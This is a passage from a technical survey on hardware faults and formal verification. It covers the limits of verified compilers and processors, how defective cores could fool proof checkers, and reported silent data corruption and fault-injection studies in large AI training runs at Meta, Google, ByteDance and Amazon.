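Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, went further and verified the processor's design. They built a simple processor called Silver and proved that its circuit description, written in the hardware language Verilog, carries out Silver's instructions correctly. They combined this proof with CakeML's theorem to produce, for a word-counting program, a single theorem connecting the definition of a word count to the behaviour of the circuit. They ran the program on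 an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Silver took about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two to three seconds.

| Proof | What it still assumes |
|---|---|
| seL4 in 2009 | Correct compiler, assembly code and hardware |
| seL4 with checked binary code | Correct assembly code, start-up code and hardware |
| CakeML on ordinary processors | Correct operating system, instruction model and silicon |
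| CakeML on Silver | Correct circuit-building software, FPGA chip and memory |

Every row includes the physical hardware, and more work on the design would not remove it. Suppose a factory makes two chips from the same verified design, and one has a transistor that switches too slowly. Every theorem about the design applies equally to both, so none can imply that a particular chip works.

Even a proof that covers every logic gate cannot show that the factory made each gate properly. Lööw and colleagues mention the FM9001, an earlier verified processor that LSI Logic manufactured from a netlist, which is a list of components and the connections between them. A proof about a netlist can show only that the right gates are connected in the right way.

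Verifying a design protects against design bugs. An attempt to prove the Pentium's division circuit correct would have failed at the five missing entries in its lookup table that could cause wrong results.

Lööw and colleagues also found a purely logical flaw that had gone unnoticed in CakeML's main compiler theorem. Part of the theorem's assumption about the computer's starting state contradicted itself, so the theorem was true but applied to no machine. That mistake was easy to fix. A defective processor is harder to deal with because the assumption it violates is reasonable and most machines satisfy it.

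The seL4 developers accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to confirm them by other means. For processors, the main way is screening. Passing a test makes it more likely that a processor follows the model, but doesn't prove that it does.

### How a faulty core could accept a false proof

A proof assistant also runs on a processor, so a defective core could in principle make it accept an invalid proof. However, most of its work does not need to be reliable. In Coq, the proof assistant behind CompCert, procedures called tactics build a proof, and a smaller program called the kernel then checks it. If a core makes a mistake while running a tactic, the result is usually an invalid proof, which the kernel rejects.

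The dangerous errors are therefore the ones in the kernel. For a faulty core to make the kernel accept a false proof, all of the following must happen:

1. The proof contains an invalid step.
2. The core makes an error that affects the check of that step.
3. The error makes the step look valid or causes the kernel to skip the check.
4. The kernel does not crash, and no other check fails.

If the proof is valid, an error can make the kernel wrongly reject it, but not accept a false proof. Suppose the kernel checks that 2 + 2 equals 4 by doing the addition. Almost any error in the sum will make the two sides differ, and the kernel will reject a correct step. The kernel would accept the false claim that 2 + 2 equals 5 only if the core returned exactly 5. Errors in memory addresses are likely to crash the kernel.

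A single hardware error at certain points could make a proof checker give the wrong answer. The result of a comparison is yes or no, so one wrong bit or jump can reverse it. Checkers also save time by storing which expressions they have already compared. If a core miscalculates a hash, as one did at Alibaba, the checker might look up the wrong entry and treat two different expressions as equal.

The risk is greater when a program searches for proofs by trial and error. It may submit millions of invalid attempts, and it stops at the first attempt the checker accepts. A defect that hides one invalid step in a billion would hardly matter to a person checking a single finished proof, but it could matter to such a search.

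A faulty core can also corrupt the theorem itself. If it changes "n < 10" to "n < 11" before the proof assistant starts, the kernel may correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. Reservoir, the package index for the proof assistant Lean, includes Comparator, a tool that checks whether a submitted proof proves the intended statement. Comparator would detect the change if it had an undamaged copy of the original statement.

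### Checking a proof twice

People can protect themselves against most of these errors by checking the proof again on another machine, preferably with a different checker. This takes fairly little processor time. In late November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests proof checkers for Lean, compared 36 of them, written in languages ranging from C++ and Rust to COBOL. In its *Test "mathlib"*, 25 accepted the whole of Mathlib, a very large library of mathematics. The official checker needed about 34 minutes of processor time and the fastest needed 63 seconds.

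A different checker helps because it carries out different instructions in a different order, so even two processors with the same weakness would probably not make an error at the same step of the proof. A second checker also protects against software bugs, which may well be the greater danger. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, although they think someone is very unlikely to exploit one by accident.

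At Alibaba's rate of 3.61 defective processors per ten thousand, the chance that two independently chosen processors are both defective is 0.000361², or about 1.3 in ten million. At Google's rate of about ten per ten thousand, it is one in a million.

This is much higher than the chance of accepting a false proof, because both processors would also have to hide the proof's invalid step. Nobody has measured how often a defective processor would do this. If the chance were one in a thousand, which is probably far too high for most defects, the results would be as follows:

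| | One processor | Two independent processors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all are defective | 361 in a million | 1.3 in ten million |
| Chance that all accept a given invalid proof because of a defect | 3.6 in ten million | 1.3 in ten trillion |

The second column is correct only if the two checks are independent, and there are several ways in which they might not be.

Checking a proof again on the same server may not catch a processor's error, because the second run may use the same core. A different core may also be defective, since about half of Alibaba's faulty processors had defects in every core. Comparator can run a second checker, nanoda, so that only one of the two has to be correct, but both rely on the same processor if they run on the same machine.

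**The chips may have the same design.** Suppose half of a fleet's processors are of Alibaba's worst design, with 9.29 defects per ten thousand, and half are of its best, with 0.082. If an operator picks two processors at random, the chance that both are defective is about 2.2 in ten million. If the operator instead picks both from one randomly chosen design, the chance roughly doubles to 4.3 in ten million, which is still very small.

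**The checkers may have the same bug.** In the Lean Kernel Arena tests, six checkers wrongly accepted the same invalid proof. Some have similar names, such as nanoclo and nanoclo-fortran, and may share code. Lean4Lean, a checker for Lean, is itself written in Lean. The paper that introduced it, *Lean4Lean* (2024), acknowledges reasons not to write a truly independent checker in Lean. For example, a bug in Lean's compiler could affect both the checker and the proofs it is supposed to check.

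If one machine prepares the proof file for both checkers and corrupts the theorem in it, both will check the wrong statement and get the same result, even on healthy processors.

### Proofs that allow for a single fault

Some researchers have included hardware faults in the proof instead of assuming that the hardware works, as Perry, Mackey and colleagues did in *Fault-Tolerant Typed Assembly Language* (2007). In their system, as in SWIFT, a program does each calculation twice and compares the results before it writes to memory, but special instructions make the comparison.

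A checker examines the program before it runs and confirms that the two copies stay separate. The check is needed because a compiler might remove the second copy to save time or let both copies use the same intermediate result. The researchers proved that, with at most one fault during a run, any program that passes the check either produces correct output or detects the fault before it writes anything wrong. The protected programs took 34% longer to run than the originals.

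Elsman (2007) describes an earlier design that does each basic operation three times and takes a majority vote. Its proof guarantees that the program runs correctly despite one transient fault.

Assuming at most one fault is reasonable for radiation, which rarely strikes twice in a short time, but a defective core can make thousands of errors. On the core with the stuck adder, all the copies would produce the same wrong result, and neither design would detect it. This does not contradict either theorem, because more than one fault has occurred.

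When a defect is less consistent, as many were in ITHICA's trial, these programs would catch some of its errors in practice, but the theorems do not guarantee that they will.

A more suitable assumption would be that one core may make any number of errors while the others work correctly. A proof based on this assumption could guarantee detection only if the two copies ran on different cores, and something reliable would still have to compare the results.

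### Rely and the probability of a correct result

Carbin, Misailovic and Rinard (2013) accept that some errors will go undetected and calculate how likely a result is to be correct. Their paper, *Verifying Quantitative Reliability for Programs That Execute on Unreliable Hardware*, presents Rely, a programming language for applications such as video processing, where an occasional error does little harm. The programmer states how reliable each result must be, and the hardware's specification gives the chance that each operation works. Rely then checks whether the program meets those requirements.

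In their main example, a program compares a block of 16 × 16 pixels with 20 other blocks to find the most similar one. Each comparison involves 2,564 unreliable operations, about ten for each pixel, and each operation has a one in ten million chance of failing. The chance that all the operations succeed is:

**(1 − 10⁻⁷)^(20 × 2,564) ≈ 0.9949**

The programmer asked for at least 0.99, so the program passes. The true reliability may be higher, because the program can make an error and still choose the right block. If a loop has no fixed limit on its repetitions, Rely assigns a reliability of zero to any value that the loop repeatedly updates with unreliable operations.

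Rely's calculation gives each type of operation the same chance of failure every time it runs. For defective processors, this can be right on average but misleading for a particular machine. Suppose 361 in every million processors always get a certain calculation wrong and the rest always get it right, so that the average reliability is 99.964%. If a program does the calculation ten times, multiplying the probabilities gives a 99.64% chance that all ten results are correct. But 99.964% of processors get all ten right, and the others get all ten wrong. The calculated figure is a safe lower limit for a processor chosen at random, but it is far too high for a defective one.

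Carbin and colleagues also suggest that a program can repeat a calculation if a quick check rejects the result. This works well for soft errors, but on a core that makes the same mistake every time, the program would keep repeating the calculation until something moved it to another core.

Another difficulty is that Rely requires some parts of the processor to be perfect, including the control unit, which fetches, decodes and schedules instructions. The fault that Vavelidou and colleagues simulated, which let a multiplication start too early, was in this kind of circuit. Operators would also need to know how often each instruction fails on their machines, but the published surveys count defective processors instead.

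### Proofs that assume machines only crash

Proofs about distributed systems, in which several machines work together, often assume that a faulty machine simply stops.

In a Raft cluster of five machines, a candidate needs at least three votes to become leader. Any two groups of three share at least one machine, and each machine votes only once per election, so two candidates cannot both win. This argument still holds if one or two machines crash, because a crashed machine does not vote again. But a defective processor could corrupt a machine's record of its vote and cause it to vote twice, which could let two candidates win the same election.

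Now suppose that machines 1, 2 and 3 vote for candidate A. Machine 3 has a defective core, which wrongly computes that the machine has not voted yet, so the machine also votes for candidate B. Machines 4 and 5 vote for B too, which gives B three votes as well. The system then has two leaders, which may accept conflicting changes to the same data. The proof is still correct, but it does not cover a machine that keeps running and votes twice.

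A proof for a Byzantine fault-tolerant system would cover this case, because it allows a faulty machine to send any message.

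## What operators of large AI training runs have reported

Large AI training runs average the results of all their processors at every step, so an error on one processor can change the whole model. They usually lack the voting that lets healthy machines in a Byzantine fault-tolerant system overrule a faulty one.

### How one error reaches every device

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, over many thousands of steps. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so a group of accelerators holds each copy. In each step, every group processes different training data and calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change to their weights. Engineers call this synchronous training.

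Suppose four groups of accelerators calculate gradients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3 for one weight, which average 0.25. If a defective accelerator turns the 0.3 into 30.3, the average becomes 7.75, and all four groups change the weight 31 times as much as they should. Their copies of the model still match, so comparing them afterwards does not detect the error. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that this averaging also hides where the error began.

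Averaging over more groups reduces the effect of an ordinary error. With 1,000 groups, an error of 30 in one gradient would shift the average by only 0.03. More groups do not help against "not a number" (NaN), because any sum that includes NaN is also NaN.

Meta describes two common patterns in its 2025 engineering post. In the first, a defective accelerator produces a NaN, which spreads to the entire cluster and can halt training. Engineers struggle to find the source because every device then has NaNs. In the second, which Meta calls corrupted gradient variance, the wrong gradients look plausible. Training seems to continue normally but stops improving the model or becomes unstable, and engineers may not notice for weeks or months.

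A NaN does not prove that hardware is at fault. Wan and colleagues examined a month of large training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. They traced three of four NaN incidents to infrastructure, which includes hardware, and one to a mistake in the training code.

### What Google and Meta have counted

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first models of that name, gave the first well-known figure. It stated that silent data corruption could be expected to affect training every week or two. Google trained the largest model on TPUs, its own AI chips, but did not say how many, so the figure cannot be converted into a rate per chip.

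*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, which Meta published in July 2024, lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs). Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed six of them, or one every nine days, to silent data corruption. The 54 days amount to about 21 million GPU-hours (16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours), so there was one such interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

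This rate covers only errors that stopped the run and that engineers then recognised as corruption. An error that slightly changed some weights would not appear in a list of interruptions. The rate is also imprecise because it is based on only six cases. The average over many repeats of the same run might plausibly be anywhere from two to 13.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) gives later figures from Meta for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Silent corruption and other numerical problems accounted for 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. The number of interruptions therefore depends on both how many servers are defective and how long each one stays in use.

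The 2026 paper also gives an overall rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each server has eight GPUs, the 37 interruptions occurred over roughly 73 days, at a rate of one per 1.5 million GPU-hours. That is more than twice the Llama 3 rate, but it covers a broader category, so corruption may not have become more common.

Google has more recently counted affected training steps instead of interruptions. During training of the Gemini 2.5 models, its system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that about 0.25% of steps needed repeating and that 6% of the repeats revealed real corruption. In 100,000 steps, this would mean 250 repeats and 15 corrupted steps. The true number may be higher, because a corrupted step with normal-looking measurements would not trigger a repeat. Google usually identified the faulty chip within minutes,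 while on earlier runs this could take many hours.

### Defective GPUs at ByteDance

The most detailed account of defective accelerators in production comes from ByteDance. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 23 defective GPUs from the company's clusters. It also describes SDCHunter, a diagnosis system that had found 40 defective GPUs in production by the time the paper was submitted. It does not give the size of the fleet, so a defect rate cannot be calculated from either number.

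Ten of the 23 GPUs failed offline tests that used real training work. The other 13 disrupted live training, often in ways that looked like software bugs. One job was training a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. A defective GPU miscalculated how many pieces each subnetwork would receive, and the program crashed later because two sets of data had different sizes. The error message pointed to a line of code that was correct.

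In another case, the loss (prediction error) suddenly jumped. Engineers ran training from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, ten times in total. The loss jumped in six of the runs, often at different steps. A bug in the code would normally cause a jump at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware. They took the machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

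### How the defective GPUs behaved

A quarter of the faults appeared in tests before deployment and another quarter in the first two months of use. A further 10% appeared within six months, and 40% after about a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute the faults to gradual wear rather than manufacturing defects.

The dates alone are weak evidence for the researchers' explanation, because a GPU that was defective from the start might make its first noticeable error a year later. Two other findings support it better. Error rates usually rose once a GPU had started to fail, and the vendor's analysis suggested that heavy use had gradually changed the electrical resistance of some circuits.

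Only four of the 23 GPUs made their first detected error in an ordinary matrix multiplication. Others first failed in attention, in normalisation (which keeps numbers within a suitable range) or in calculating an average. A checksum that protects only matrix multiplication could therefore miss many of these defects.

The researchers tested the four GPUs with several number formats. All four multiplied matrices correctly in both 16-bit floating-point formats, but three made errors in standard 32-bit format and three in 64-bit. The researchers suggest that circuits for more precise numbers are more likely to fail because they are larger and more complex. Four GPUs are too few to establish this, but the results show that a test in one format can miss a defect that causes errors in another.

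In a separate test of three GPUs with 32-bit numbers, two made errors across the whole range of inputs. The third failed only in certain ranges, and its results were off by less than 0.001 on average. Memory-error counts, temperatures and clock speeds did not reveal the defects.

To measure how often each defect caused an error, the researchers repeatedly ran the work that had first revealed the problem. Some GPUs failed every time, while others failed as rarely as once in 100 million repeats. The researchers estimate that if an error visibly affected the loss in only 0.01% of training steps, finding the faulty GPU by repeating whole steps would take almost three times as much computing as the entire training run.

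### What standard tests missed

The usual way to look for a faulty GPU is to run synthetic microbenchmarks, short artificial programs that perform the same kind of calculation over and over. Zheng and colleagues found that these missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs:

| Method | Share of confirmed defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
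| NVIDIA's hardware diagnostics | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| Checking values inside the training process against calculated limits | 50% |
| Watching the loss and the size of the gradients | 25% |
| Hardware Sentinel | 17.5% |
| SDCHunter | 100% |

Hardware Sentinel, which looks for suspicious patterns of software exceptions, came last in this comparison, although Meta reports that the tool outperforms test programs in Meta's own fleet. The researchers say that by the time abnormal behaviour appears in a GPU's logs, it is too late to detect the corruption.

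The table probably understates how useful standard tests are, because GPUs that fail them before deployment never reach a training job. A second study from the company, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. The vendor's diagnostics caught only two of eight defective machines, compared with about 70% in earlier work at ByteDance. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to strict testing before deployment, which all eight machines had passed.

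SDCHunter's 100% is also less impressive than it looks, because its production record consists of the defective GPUs it found. Any it missed would probably be absent from the comparison.

### How SDCHunter finds the faulty GPU

SDCHunter relies on deterministic training, in which healthy hardware always produces bit-identical results from the same starting point. Training is not normally deterministic, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions, which can change when a network link fails or when calculations finish in a different order. ByteDance fixes the order of these operations and makes the random numbers repeatable. This changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and reduced debugging time by 70%.

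After an alarm, such as a crash or a jump in the loss, the diagnosis proceeds as follows:

1. SDCHunter returns to the latest checkpoint and divides the groups of GPUs into two halves. Both halves receive the same data, so each group has a counterpart that should calculate exactly the same numbers.
2. It replays fewer than 100 training steps. Within each group, different GPUs handle different layers of the model and pass their results on. SDCHunter calculates a hash of the results at each of these handovers.
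3. It compares the hashes of each pair of counterparts. If they differ, it can run the same work on spare healthy machines to determine which group is wrong.
4. It removes the faulty group, and training resumes from the last verified checkpoint on the remaining machines.
5. Away from the live job, it repeats the problematic step on the faulty group and on a healthy one. This time it hashes all the intermediate results. The earliest mismatch shows which calculation went wrong and which GPU performed it.
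6. It repeats the failing work on that GPU many times to confirm the defect.

For example, suppose groups A and B process the same data and their hashes match after the first ten layers but differ after the next ten. If a healthy group C agrees with B, the fault is in group A, probably on a GPU that handles layers 11 to 20. Training can continue without group A while SDCHunter finds the exact GPU.

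The two-stage search avoids the slowdown of checking everything on the whole cluster. In one measurement, checking the output of every calculation made training take almost eight times as long, while checking only the data that GPUs sent each other added 4.3% to the training time. Detailed monitoring can also hide the fault. When the researchers closely monitored two defective GPUs, the GPUs' error rates fell, probably because the extra work changed the timing of the calculations.

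### How accurate SDCHunter is and what it costs

Zheng and colleagues also inserted artificial errors into training, which gives a more independent measure of detection than the production record. SDCHunter detected 91% of these errors, on average three steps after they occurred, and identified the right GPU each time. Monitoring the training loss detected 16%, after an average of 127 steps.

SDCHunter increased training time by 1.1% to 3.9% in tests with 128 and 512 GPUs. Hashing all the intermediate results increased it by 71% to 591%. In production, training could resume within an hour after the faulty group was isolated, and finding and confirming the individual GPU took less than another hour.

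The one-hour figure is hard to reconcile with the rarest defects. A GPU that fails once in 100 million repeats would have to repeat the work about 28,000 times a second to produce one error an hour on average. This is possible for a very short calculation but not for a whole training step.

The method also needs at least one healthy group for comparison. If all the groups made the same mistake, their hashes would match. Zheng and colleagues consider this unlikely because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently.

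### Errors that caused no visible problem

Aegis, the system in Lei and colleagues' study, looks for errors while training appears normal, whereas SDCHunter starts searching only when something has visibly gone wrong. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Aegis compares hashes of the two versions, which should be identical. It also uses checksums on a sample of matrix multiplications and attention calculations, and repeats suspicious ones when the GPUs would otherwise be idle.

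In 35 million GPU-hours of production training, Aegis found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 defective GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a NaN. Incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second, which the researchers attribute to removing defective GPUs.

These results show how strongly a reported rate depends on the method of detection:

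| Training runs | What the operator counted | GPU-hours per event |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | Interruptions attributed to silent corruption | 3.5 million |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 2026 | Interruptions from numerical problems | About 1.5 million |
| ByteDance with Aegis, 2026 | Incidents with a visible failure | 11.7 million |
| ByteDance with Aegis, 2026 | All incidents found | 1.9 million |

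ByteDance had five invisible incidents for every visible one. At the same ratio, Meta would have had about 30 unnoticed incidents during the Llama 3 run in addition to the six it reported. This is only an illustration, since the ratio is based on three visible incidents and the companies use different hardware and tests.

The share of defective GPUs is harder to estimate. The jobs that Aegis monitored used up to around 10,000 GPUs. If the same 10,000 had done all the work, it would have taken about five months, and 13 of them would have been defective. This is close to Meta's figure of one fault per thousand devices, but the share would be lower if ByteDance spread the work over more GPUs. If each of Meta's seven faulty servers had one defective GPU, about two per ten thousand GPUs were defective. Both estimates leave out GPUs that failed tests before training began.

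On one of the eight machines that Lei and colleagues studied closely, the corruption came from the GPU's memory rather than a faulty calculation. A bit flipped without triggering the memory's error-correcting code. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, rule out memory as a source of their incidents because such codes protect it.

Lei and colleagues also describe a GPU that passed every offline test after a reboot but had the same fault again a month later. An operator relying on those tests would have returned a defective GPU to service.

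### How much corruption remains in finished models

None of these operators reports how many undetected errors reached a finished model. Aegis gives the best indication that the number is not zero, but it checks only a sample of some calculations and skips others. Other methods found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that Aegis did not check. Lei and colleagues also repeated whole training tasks and got matching losses, which is reassuring, but they say they cannot rule out further errors.

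Google's experience also suggests that existing checks miss some defects. Its Ironwood chip, introduced in 2025, repeats a random sample of vector calculations on idle neighbouring circuits. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, report that this has consistently identified defective units that all other screening had missed. They do not say how many units it identified or what work those units had done before.

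After finding a defective chip, operators usually return to a checkpoint saved before the problem became visible, but the chip may already have corrupted that checkpoint. Zheng and colleagues estimate that if an error visibly affects the loss in 0.01% of steps, the effect takes about 10,000 steps to appear, and by then the error may have affected ten or more checkpoints.

An operator could measure the remaining corruption by repeating an entire deterministic run on different hardware and comparing the weights at each checkpoint, which would roughly double the cost of training. The comparison would show whether errors had changed the model, but not whether they had made it worse. Researchers have studied the effect on model quality by training smaller models on hardware known to be faulty.

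## Controlled experiments on AI training with faulty hardware

To find out how defective hardware affects a model, researchers need to know how the model would have turned out without the defect. Some have trained the same model on both faulty and healthy machines. Others have used only healthy machines and inserted artificial errors into some runs, a method called fault injection. Earlier injection studies mostly tested fully trained models or networks much smaller than today's language models.

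### Faulty machines paired with healthy ones

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, by Jeffrey Ma of Harvard University and three researchers at Amazon Web Services, reports the main experiment on real defects. A cloud provider lent the team 15 nodes (servers with several AI accelerators each) that had failed its tests because of silent corruption. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail only after a period of training.

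The team paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both at the same time, with the same data and settings. The XLA compiler kept the instruction order fixed, and the team confirmed that any two healthy nodes produced identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

One early error changes the inputs to every later calculation, so a simple comparison would soon find differences everywhere. To isolate new errors, the researchers overwrote the faulty node's numbers with the correct ones from its partner. They did this at different intervals in three experiments:

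| Experiment | When they corrected the faulty node | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Single computations | After each main block of each layer | Share and size of the wrong numbers |
| One training step | After each step | Error in the gradient |
| A whole training period | Never | Loss and difference in the weights |

### Errors in single computations and in the gradient

The first experiment used a model with 4 billion weights, half as many as Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each layer has two main blocks, attention and a feed-forward network. The researchers checked both in the forward pass, which calculates the model's predictions, and in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients.

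Twelve of the 15 nodes made errors, at very different rates. On Node 11, 2.9% of the numbers from the forward attention blocks were wrong. Node 15 made errors only in the backward pass through the feed-forward blocks, where about one number in 135 trillion was wrong.

In the worst case on Node 10, the wrong results of a forward attention block were off by an average of 1,120 times the correct value. Such ratios can exaggerate the damage when the correct value is very small. A result of 0.001 instead of 0.000001 is a thousand times too large, but it hardly matters if the numbers around it are close to 1.

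The errors often came in bursts. Nodes 7 and 14 worked correctly most of the time, while Nodes 10 and 11 made unusually many errors in the first few steps. The researchers suggest that starting a training run puts more load on the whole system.

Checking the nodes also seemed to make them fail less often. Node 14 rarely made an error when the team compared results after every block, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. The frequent comparisons left the accelerators less busy, so the error rates from the first experiment are probably lower than those in normal training.

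In the second experiment, the team trained a full 8-billion-weight model for 2,500 steps and measured the error in each step's gradient:

**Relative error = length of (faulty gradient − correct gradient) / length of correct gradient**

For example, if a model has two weights and the correct gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5. If a faulty node calculates (3, 4.25), the difference has a length of 0.25, so the relative error is 5%.

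The largest error in any step was 5.1%, on Node 11. Half of the nodes never exceeded 0.8%. All 15 nodes had some error in this experiment, including the three that had none in the first.

### What happened over a whole training period

In the third experiment, the researchers let the errors accumulate for 2,500 steps. The loss on every faulty node was almost identical to that of its healthy partner, but their weights drifted apart. Node 13 produced no errors for the first 450 steps, and then its weights quickly diverged from its partner's.

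Most nodes drifted at similar speeds, even though their error rates differed by many orders of magnitude. The researchers conclude that the errors start the drift, but its speed depends more on how sharply the loss changes when the weights change than on the error rate. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor measure of how much corruption occurred.

The experiment covered little more than the first 2,000 steps of a planned 100,000. These steps were a warm-up, during which the learning rate (how much each step changes the weights) increased gradually.

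The team also fine-tuned a finished model, Mistral 7B, on the faulty nodes. Fine-tuning is further training for a particular task, in this case answering multiple-choice questions. With 15 nodes and six sets of questions, there were 90 results:

| Result compared with the healthy node | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Identical answers | 28 |
| Some different answers, with accuracy at most 2.8 percentage points lower | 60 |
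| Accuracy of 0% | 2 |

Both failures occurred on Node 6. On one of the two question sets, the healthy node's model scored 90.8% and the original model before fine-tuning scored 56.3%. Node 6's loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and its final model got every question wrong. Random guessing would have scored better, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Other nodes had similar jumps in the middle of fine-tuning, but their models recovered.

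An operator could not have identified Node 6 as the most harmful node from the earlier experiments. Fewer than two in a billion of its forward attention results were wrong, and its gradient error never exceeded 0.4%. Node 11 had the highest values on both measures, yet it completed all six fine-tuning tasks with normal accuracy.

For comparison with the 60 intermediate results, the researchers fine-tuned the model again on a healthy node with the training data in a different order. They write that the faulty nodes changed no more answers than this did, but their full results show an exception on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The new order changed 14.6% of the answers on that set, while six faulty nodes changed more, up to 21.5%. The models trained on faulty nodes still all scored at least as high as the healthy node's 84.2% on these questions, and one reached 88.3%.

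### Why unstable training suffers more

The three Amazon researchers ran a follow-up on 12 faulty nodes. They trained a 24-layer model for 5,000 steps and varied two settings that affect training stability, the learning rate and β₂. β₂ is a setting in Adam, a common training method that scales each weight's changes according to the recent size of its gradients. A higher β₂ makes Adam average gradient size over more steps, roughly 20 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999.

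| Learning rate | β₂ | Final loss on the worst node | Nodes whose loss was more than 0.5% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.17% too high | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.32% too high | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | Training failed | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.99 | 0.27% too high | 0 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 3.08% too high | 6 |

The same kinds of defect did serious damage in unstable training but almost none in stable training. Operators face a dilemma, because the learning rate of 0.005 also gave the lowest loss on healthy hardware.

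Training seems to be most vulnerable during the warm-up. When the researchers trained the model on a healthy node for the first 2,000 steps before moving it to the faulty ones, the worst final loss at a learning rate of 0.005 was only 0.05% too high.

Training settings that are stable on healthy hardware can still produce a worse model on faulty hardware. With a learning rate of 0.002 and a β₂ of 0.99, training from step 3,000 onwards was stable on the healthy node, but five faulty nodes finished with a loss more than 0.5% too high.

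The evidence on model size is weaker. The team tried two models with larger hidden sizes (the number of values that represent each piece of text inside the model). The final loss was at most 0.13% too high, except on one node that made no errors with the standard model but produced NaNs with the largest hidden size. Skipping the steps with NaNs did not save that run, because the gradients had already become too large.

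On another node, a model with a hidden size of 1,024 triggered no errors, while one with 2,048 did. Small models may not use the faulty circuit, or may not keep the accelerators busy enough to trigger errors. An operator who tests hardware with a small model could therefore approve a node that will fail with a larger model.

### Why exponent bits matter more than fraction bits

The effect of an error also depends on which bit it changes. A bfloat16 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Its value is:

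**± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)**

The number 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so it has an exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary, and the fraction bits 1000000, which stand for 0.5. Flipping a single bit has the following effects:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | 0.754 |
| First fraction bit | 0.5 |
| Last exponent bit | 1.5 |
| First exponent bit | 2.55 × 10³⁸ |

No flip in the fraction can change a normal number by more than half its value. Flipping the first exponent bit changes a stored exponent of 126 to 254, which multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸. The result is close to the largest number that bfloat16 can hold, so later calculations easily turn it into infinity or NaN. The same flip can also turn a very large number into a tiny one, which does little damage if the correct number would have had little influence.

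### LLM-PRISM and thousands of simulated defects

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) used simulated defects to run far more tests than a few faulty machines would allow. The team, which included NVIDIA researchers, simulated NVIDIA's H100 GPU from its circuit design, fixed single points in the circuits at 0 or 1, and recorded over 6,000 patterns of wrong output. For example, a fault in a matrix unit flipped the same bit in 3 × 3 patches of the result, while a fault in a cache corrupted a whole row.

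The researchers selected the patterns that the chip's own checks would have missed and inserted them into training runs of GPT-2, an older language model, in versions with 124 million and 355 million weights. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of them with a simulated defect. They also set an error rate, the chance that the defect corrupts a given training step. A rate of 1 represents a fault that is always active, and a low rate represents an occasional one.

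In total they completed 7,664 training runs. They judged the models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. The normal value was 28.54, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 29 equally likely words. Healthy runs varied by up to 1%, so the team counted anything within 1% as unchanged. The results for the smaller model were as follows:

| Number format | Unchanged | Changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
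|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Across both models and all three formats, 57% to 76% of runs were unchanged. Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format as the most resilient because the runs that finished had almost normal perplexity. However, it also had by far the most crashes. Crashes waste time but reveal that something is wrong, so the ranking makes sense only for an operator who is more worried about a damaged model than about lost time.

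Several conditions affected the outcome:

- **How often the error occurred.** Error rates of up to 0.01 had no measurable effect on perplexity. Damage appeared at rates of 0.05 and above.
- **When it began.** Faults that started at step 2,571 did more harm than those that started at step 5,142 or 7,713, which agrees with the Amazon finding about early training.
- **Which calculation it affected.** At high error rates, about 60% of runs crashed when the errors were in the forward pass or in the gradients that one layer passes back to another. Errors in the gradients of the weights themselves did little harm.

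The researchers attribute the last result partly to averaging, which dilutes one GPU's error when the 16 GPUs combine their weight gradients. This explanation seems incomplete, because an error in the forward pass also reaches the weights through a gradient that the GPUs average. A more important difference may be that an error in the forward pass spreads through all the later layers, while an error in a weight gradient affects only the corresponding weights.

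Typical results can hide rare but severe damage. With 16-bit numbers and an error in every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, almost exactly normal. But in the worst 5% of runs it was 192 or more, even though training finished without a crash.

The 57% to 76% figure depends on the mixture of error rates and fault locations that the researchers chose, so it is not the chance that a real defective GPU will be harmless.

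### A larger study of one-off errors

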